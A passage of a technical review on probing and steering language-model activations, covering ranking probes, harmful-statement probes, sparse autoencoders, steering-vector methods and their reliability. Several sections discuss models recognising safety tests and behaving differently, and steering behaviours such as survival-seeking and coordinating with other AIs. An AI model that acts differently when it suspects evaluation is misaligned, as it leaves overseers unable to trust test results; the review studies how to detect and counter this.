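Stoehr and colleagues tested these losses on six datasets. Three rely on general knowledge, such as the sizes of countries or the intensity of adjectives, and three rely on information in the prompt, such as product reviews. The probes generally ranked items better than prompting did on DeBERTa and GPT-2, which have 100 and 124 million parameters, but the difference was small on MPT-7B, which has 7 billion. The triplet loss was the best probing method on average.

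The chance baseline for these scores is above 50% because, as with CCS, the researchers keep whichever direction scores better. A random order of five items therefore gets about 66% of its pairs right. In the main experiment, they also trained and tested each probe on the same list. Probes trained on several lists and tested on others found some common ranking direction, especially when the lists were similar, as with adjectives or reviews. All three models are small and old, and the narrow gap on MPT-7B suggests that a current model might rank the items just as well if asked directly.

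### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to pairs of statements. In some pairs, one statement expresses a prejudice and the other a harmless alternative, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In others, one statement is the other with "not" added. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so every pair gives four probabilities: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and t⁺ and t⁻ for the harmful one.

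The method leaves the CCS loss as it is and adds two measures of the trained probe's answers. The first, polar consistency (PC), compares agreeing with the safe statement to rejecting the harmful one, and rejecting the safe one to agreeing with the harmful one:

PC = ½ [(s⁺ − t⁻)² + (s⁻ − t⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − t⁺) · sign(t⁻ − s⁻)

Despite its name, it is best when close to zero. It turns negative when the probe prefers the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other. The second measure, the contradiction index (CI), is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

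CI = s⁺t⁺ + s⁻t⁻

The first four rows below are examples from the paper. The last two apply its formulas to further cases.

| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | t⁺ | t⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Prefers the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
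| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Same output for everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Detects only whether "not" is present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have nearly the same values, so the measures cannot show which side the probe favors. The last row is more troubling. In that pair the harmful statement contains "not", and the probe answers "Yes" to any statement without it. Its values are perfect, and they would stay perfect if the safe statement contained "not" instead. The probe's accuracy would reveal the problem. In the dataset of negations, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so the probe would be right only about 53% of the time. The two measures therefore mean little without an accuracy figure, which requires labels.

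Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters on 622 mixed pairs and 625 negation pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 62.5% at 52.4% of layers and reached 75% at 28%. In smaller models, accuracy exceeded 62.5% at only 19% of layers and reached 75% at only 1.6%. At the layers of the larger models where accuracy reached 75%, the median PC was 0.055 and the median CI was 0.410. Instruction-tuned models were more accurate and more consistent than base models.

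As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, while the differences between negated and reworded pairs were only 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. So an arbitrary extra token does not produce good values. But the replacement removes both the word "not" and its meaning, so this control cannot show which one the probe used.

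The concept being read is also uncertain, because the safe statements are usually truer, kinder and more socially acceptable than the harmful ones. Schouten and Bloem found that pleasantness was the first direction in COPA, and these pairs would bring out the same feature. Adding unpleasant facts and flattering falsehoods would help separate harmfulness from these other qualities.

### Evaluation awareness

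A model that distinguishes tests from ordinary use might behave better in a safety test than elsewhere. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used paired instructions to look for this distinction in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each of their 16 pairs of prompts, one begins with a phrase such as "You are talking to a real user" and the other with one such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Their direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token, so the instructions also determine its sign.

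They tested it on prompts from other sources: 100 from MASK, a test of honesty, and 100 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated the test with ten different samples. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions have to average 0.5, because every direction is as likely as its reverse, but their individual results also stayed close to 0.5 at all layers. The direction from the pairs therefore separates the two sets better than a random one does.

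The direction may still separate the two sets of prompts for another reason. MASK prompts often assign the model a role and pressure it to say something false, and the researchers note that the two sets differ in topic, style and length. They think these features are unlikely to dominate the direction, because the 16 pairs match in all three. Matching keeps style from directly shaping the direction, but a direction for "AI evaluator" can still overlap with one for formal or artificial prompts. The researchers cite a 2026 paper by Devbunova that warns against confusing evaluation awareness with prompt format. Rewriting the same benchmark questions as casual requests would be a stricter test.

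Nemotron3-49B's results depended heavily on which tokens were scored. At the last token, its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in all the later ones, while the other models did best in deeper layers. When the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens of the prompt, the middle layers separated the two sets, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the MASK prompts tended to score as more like real use than the real conversations did. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, also gave reversed results on MASK. If the direction represented being tested, all three benchmarks should lie on the same side of ordinary conversations, so in this model it probably reflects something that varies between benchmarks.

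A language model graded 3,000 replies from each of the six models for signs that the writer suspected a test, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. Across prompts, the correlation between these grades and the probe's scores was below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The models may represent the distinction without mentioning it, or the probe may be measuring something else. Reading activations alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, though adding the direction to the activations made some models mention evaluation more often.

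### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a small network trained on activations from a large body of ordinary text, with neither pairs nor labels, and it learns to rebuild each activation from a few of thousands of directions. In its basic form, it computes

f = max(0, Wh + c) and ĥ = Vf + e

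where h is the activation, f lists how strongly each feature is present, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The columns of V are the learned directions. Training minimises the squared error |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f, which keeps most of them at zero.

In the earlier example, "cat" adds (1, 0) and "happy" adds (1, 1), so a text with both gives (2, 1). An ideal autoencoder would have (1, 0) and (1, 1) as columns of V and would represent this activation as one unit of each. It would read "cat" with the weights (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1). It therefore learns two vectors per feature, one for reading and one for rebuilding, whereas LAT uses a single vector for both.

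The features come without names, so someone has to read the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common, as Schouten and Bloem did with their two directions on COPA. A feature that responds to a character telling a lie may respond equally to an essay about lying. Picking the feature with the best score on labelled examples is quicker, but choosing among 16,384 features this way can take up to 14 bits of information from the labels. The concept may also be spread over several features or not captured by any of them. Sadiekh and colleagues preferred probes partly because they consider sparse autoencoders hard to apply across architectures, though they did not compare the two in their experiments.

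For a concept that someone can already describe, writing sixteen pairs takes far less work than training an autoencoder. If a suitable autoencoder already exists, a researcher could use it to check the pairs by running it on both halves of each honesty pair and listing the features that change most. If those were mainly features for role-play or for the word "dishonest", the pairs would need rewriting before anyone trusted a direction fitted to them.

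## Adding a direction back into the model

The evaluation-awareness direction separated two sets of prompts, but its scores did not show whether the models used it. Steering tests this more directly. A researcher adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs and observes how the output changes. If adding a truth direction makes the model treat a false statement as true, the later layers must respond to that direction. Steering is also practical because it can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights or prompt.

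### The operation and its settings

In its simplest form, steering adds a multiple of a vector to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation for one token at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The remaining layers receive h′ in place of h and run as usual. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction.

The effect depends on the layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of two Llama 2 chat models and found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. A vector computed at layer 13 also worked at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the information by then, so changing it comes too late.

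The strength α means little unless we know how long v and h are. Heidari and colleagues scale their vector to the average length of the activations at its layer, so α = 0.2 adds a vector a fifth of that length.

A weak push may change the probabilities without changing the text. Suppose a model scores "No" 3 points higher than "Yes" before converting the scores into probabilities, and each unit of α adds 1 point to "Yes". At α = 2, the probability of "Yes" rises from 5% to 27%, but a model that always writes the likelier word still writes "No". It writes "Yes" only once α exceeds 3. Too strong a push moves the activations outside the range that the later layers can handle, and the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some combinations of layer and strength.

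Zou and colleagues use two other operations. One removes the part of h that lies along v, as Roger did with the difference in means. The other adds v if h points along it and subtracts v if h points against it, which amplifies whatever the model was representing. With v = (1, 0), plain addition turns (−2, 1) into (−1, 1), removal turns it into (0, 1), and amplification turns it into (−3, 1).

Adding a direction tests whether it can change the output, while removing it tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Restoring the direction after removing it tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. Adding any large vector changes the output in some way, so the effect should also be compared with that of a random vector of the same length.

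### Vectors found by optimisation

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed how much control a single vector can give. They chose a sentence, started from a random vector, and kept GPT-2's weights fixed while they used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model gave that sentence the highest probability they could reach. They repeated this for 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, using a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation.

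Adding the vectors in layer 6 or 7 at every token made the model reproduce the sentences perfectly. Adding them only at the first token worked almost as well. On a scale where 100 is an exact match, adding the vectors to the token embeddings scored 34, and adding them just before the output scored 7.

To change a sentence's sentiment, Subramani and colleagues took the difference between the average vector for 100 positive restaurant reviews and the average for 100 negative ones, then added it to the sentence's vector. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same. At 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". A positive sentence about taste became "bitter taste" repeated over and over at 1.5, and at 2.0 it became "the taste is unpleasant". They call this method unsupervised, but the two averages depend on 200 sentiment labels.

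Such a vector is weak evidence about what the model represents, because optimisation can find a vector for almost any sentence. The model would never compute some of these vectors while reading ordinary text.

Optimisation can also run without a target. In 2024, Mack and Turner searched for vectors that, when added at an early layer, change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They then read the model's output to see what each vector did. This method comes closest to label-free probing, since nobody specifies a concept beforehand. But a person still has to interpret the vectors afterwards, as with sparse autoencoder features.

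### Vectors from prompts

The alternative is to compute the vector from the model's own activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through GPT-2-XL, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the activations at the start of a new prompt. The model had continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

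They chose this example as the most striking of three completions and had tried several prompt pairs, so counts across completions are better evidence. Adding a vector for weddings at layer 6, the most effective layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The vector also worked at the first layer, but less well.

Steering also made the text less fluent. Turner and colleagues asked models to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. When OPT, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, continued positive reviews, steering raised the share of negative continuations from 17.5% to 43.2%, and a measure of how unnatural the text was rose from 9 to 24. On the newer Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 13.8% to 26.8%, and the measure only from 5.8 to 8.6. Prompting OPT for negative text gave a share of 30.7% and much less fluent text, with a score of 53.5.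 But OPT had no instruction training, so this result is weak evidence about prompting a chat model.

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery and colleagues' method, contrastive activation addition, reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter "A" and the other with "B". One letter labels an answer that shows a behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and the other labels the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the answer letter. If the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A in half of the questions, the effects of the letters themselves cancel out. The researchers add this vector at every token after the user's prompt.

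Some properties have no clear opposite. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) therefore takes the average activation over texts that have the property and subtracts the average over a sample of ordinary training text. This removes what most activations have in common, much as normalisation does for contrast pairs.

Zou and colleagues compute a new vector for every input. They run the input with two opposite instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, subtract the activations, and add the difference to a normal run. These contrast vectors worked much better than a fixed reading vector from linear artificial tomography, but they require extra runs of the model for each input. To avoid this cost, the researchers also trained small additional weight matrices that reproduce the effect:

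target activation = h + α · (contrast vector) + β · (reading vector)

Training makes the adapted model's activations match this target. Afterwards, the model needs no added vector, but its weights have changed.

### Steering towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They changed the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. They trained a labelled probe on each head, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. Many heads were at chance, while the best reached 83.3%. During generation, they shifted only the most accurate heads:

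new head output = head output + α · σ · v

Here σ is the standard deviation of that head's outputs along v, so α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. They chose 48 heads and α = 15 by trying different values.

Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness alone by replying "I have no comment" to every question. With a small set of training questions, steering raised the main score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting solved examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the main score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Increasing α made the model say "I have no comment" more often, so part of the gain in truthfulness came from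 answering fewer questions.

They also compared steering vectors from different kinds of probe, including CCS. Each row of the table uses the strength that worked best for that vector. The last column shows how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

| Direction | α | Truthful and informative | Multiple choice | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
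| None | – | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Weights of the labelled probe | 15 | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The CCS direction did only about two points better than a random one, even though each of its pairs had one true and one false answer and the researchers used labels to set its sign. The weights of an ordinary probe trained with labels were almost as ineffective, so the problem seems to lie in using a probe's weights for steering. A user without labels could instead try steering with the difference in means between the two groups that CCS predicts, which Burns suggested for removing a feature. Li and colleagues did not test this.

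The vectors and settings from TruthfulQA also helped slightly on other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on a trivia dataset.

### What people supply

| Method | Human input |
|---|---|
| Optimisation for a sentence | The sentence, plus labelled examples for a change of style |
| Optimisation without a concept | Prompts, and an interpretation of each vector afterwards |
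| Activation addition | One pair of opposite prompts |
| Mean-centring | Texts that have the property, and ordinary texts |
| Contrast vectors | Two opposite instructions |
| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of questions with the matching answer marked |
| Inference-time intervention | Answers labelled true or false |

Choosing the layer and strength requires someone to decide which outputs show more of the behaviour, usually by checking them against known answers or having another model grade them. With methods that use opposite prompts, it is already clear which way along the direction increases the behaviour, because the person who wrote the prompts knows which one expresses it.

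### Separating and translating

Schouten and Bloem explain why a probe's weights may be a poor steering vector. A probe needs a vector n that puts the two halves of each pair on opposite sides of a boundary. Steering needs a vector t that leads from one half to the other:

x⁺ = x⁻ + a · t

Here *a* can differ between pairs. The two vectors coincide if no other feature overlaps with the one of interest. In the earlier example, where truth overlapped with an unrelated feature, *t* is (1, 0) and *n* is (1, −1)/√2, so their cosine is 0.71.

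A false statement with the other feature has the activation (0, 1). Adding (2, 0), which lies along t, gives (2, 1), the activation of a true statement with that feature. Adding (1, −1), which lies along n, gives (1, 0). A probe along n now classifies the statement as true, but the other feature has also moved halfway from present to absent. The model never produces this activation for these statements, so the later layers may not handle it well.

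This doesn't prove that t always steers better. If the later layers read truth with the weights n, a push of length one along n raises their reading by 1, while a push of the same length along t raises it by only 0.71. If the model's behaviour depends on how far the activation moves along t, the numbers are reversed. We can't tell which case holds from the geometry of the activations alone, because it depends on the later layers.

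### Comparing directions at the same side effect

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the difference in means changed predictions on ordinary text more than four times as much as the other probe directions, so some of its advantage could come from a stronger intervention. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) controlled for this by comparing directions at strengths that equally disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

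They also tested the directions between the two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length one

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for other features. When λ is very large, w points along the difference in means. In the example with t and n, w points along (1 + λ, −1), so it turns from (1, −1) at λ = 0 to (2, −1) at λ = 1, and approaches the direction (1, 0) as λ grows.

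They measured λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 1 in the example. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using labelled texts to compute every direction. Probes did best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference in means. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the difference in means.

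For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, Δμ. Steering worked better with directions closer to Δμ in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. At the main layer, a simple calculation that counts only the part of a push that lies along Δμ correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept. This favours the view that behaviour depends on movement along t.

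Results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. But the researchers had read sentiment from reviews and steered on different texts. When they used matching texts for reading and steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, though the best probe and the best steering vector still differed.

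#### From one model to another

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between the three models. The models' activations have different dimensions, so the researchers fitted a linear map from one model to another on 12,800 neutral texts. A steering vector is a change in activations, so they mapped it directly from model A to model B. A probe computes a score from an activation, so they mapped B's activations into A's space and applied A's probe there, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the reverse map, from B to A.

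Across twelve combinations of concept and model pair, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own AUROC above chance. The transferred difference in means kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases. By the thresholds set in advance, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which could account for part of the loss in steering.

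#### Abstaining instead of remembering

Their last experiment tests whether steering can bring out knowledge that a model has but does not output. They asked 4,000 factual questions, allowed the answer "I don't know", and compared each model's most likely answer with five random samples. They then steered towards "unknown", using the difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was.

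| Change after steering, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains instead of giving an inconsistent wrong answer | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Abstains instead of giving a consistent wrong answer | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Abstains instead of giving the correct answer | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering mostly removed wrong answers that the model had not been repeating. Where the most likely answer was wrong but a sampled answer was correct, steering corrected the answer in 11%, 3% and 3% of cases, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random vector. The direction therefore did not help the models retrieve facts, although there were at most 71 such questions per model. Still, the experiment shows that steering can reduce a model's false answers without increasing its true ones, as the "I have no comment" replies had already suggested.

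### How reliable steering is

An average effect can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. If steering raises the score for a behaviour by 3 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 points on the rest, the average rises by 1 point. Tan and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with contrastive activation addition in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. For many behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

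They traced part of this to the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was "A" rather than "B", or "Yes" rather than "No", although the training pairs contained both equally often. Balancing the pairs removes the average effect of a letter, but the model may still respond differently to the same vector depending on the letter.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises three further results from this work. The same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Steering vectors had weaker effects when the prompt contained added instructions for or against the behaviour. The vectors carried over best to new prompts when the model tended to show the behaviour without steering.

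#### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling the model what to do is much simpler than steering. Panickssery and colleagues compared the two on the 13B chat model, using 50 test questions per behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
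| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Steering alone had a larger effect than the prompt on four behaviours, and combining the two worked best on five. On agreement with the user, steering moved the score slightly in the wrong direction. The researchers acknowledge that better prompts might have matched steering. In AxBench, a later benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), prompting controlled models best, followed by fine-tuning, and both did better than the steering methods tested.

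Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions and had GPT-4 grade its free-text replies on a scale up to 10. In these scores, fine-tuning alone had a larger effect than steering alone on five of the seven behaviours. Agreement with the user was again an exception, as fine-tuning lowered its score from 0.58 to 0 while steering raised it to 1.26. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two.

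#### Side effects on knowledge

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering barely reduces a model's general abilities. They tested this with 570 questions from MMLU, each reduced to one right and one wrong option. Without steering, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. When they added or subtracted each of the seven vectors, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65.

Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.5, so this removed almost half of the margin over guessing. The loss matters because people would subtract this vector to get fewer invented answers. Turner and colleagues found almost no change when they tested their wedding vector on general-knowledge questions, but there is less reason to expect a topic vector to affect factual answers.

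### Steering a model's awareness of tests

Safety testers can use steering when a model seems to expect a test. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. If a direction represents being tested, a developer could push the model away from it and check whether the model behaves worse when it no longer seems to expect a test.

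Heidari and colleagues added their direction to four Qwen and Olmo models, using 1,000 prompts from the honesty test MASK. A language model graded each reply from 0, for no sign of awareness of being tested, to 3, for adapting strategically to the test. Pushing towards "AI evaluator" raised the average grade by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes about being tested, even though its probe scores barely predicted which replies would mention being tested.

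Pushing towards "real user" did not consistently lower the grade, because the grade was already close to zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether this push works, and it is the one a developer would need. A model might also stop mentioning a test but still represent being in one. To find out, a developer would have to measure the behaviour the test was designed to measure, such as lying under pressure, with and without the push.

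The Olmo models, which were published at several stages of training, also show that a direction can stay nearly the same while its effect changes. Between the three stages after the base model, the evaluation-awareness directions had cosines of at least 0.998, yet the effect of steering grew at each stage and became concentrated in fewer layers. Developers would therefore need to repeat a steering test on each new version, even if the old probe still works.
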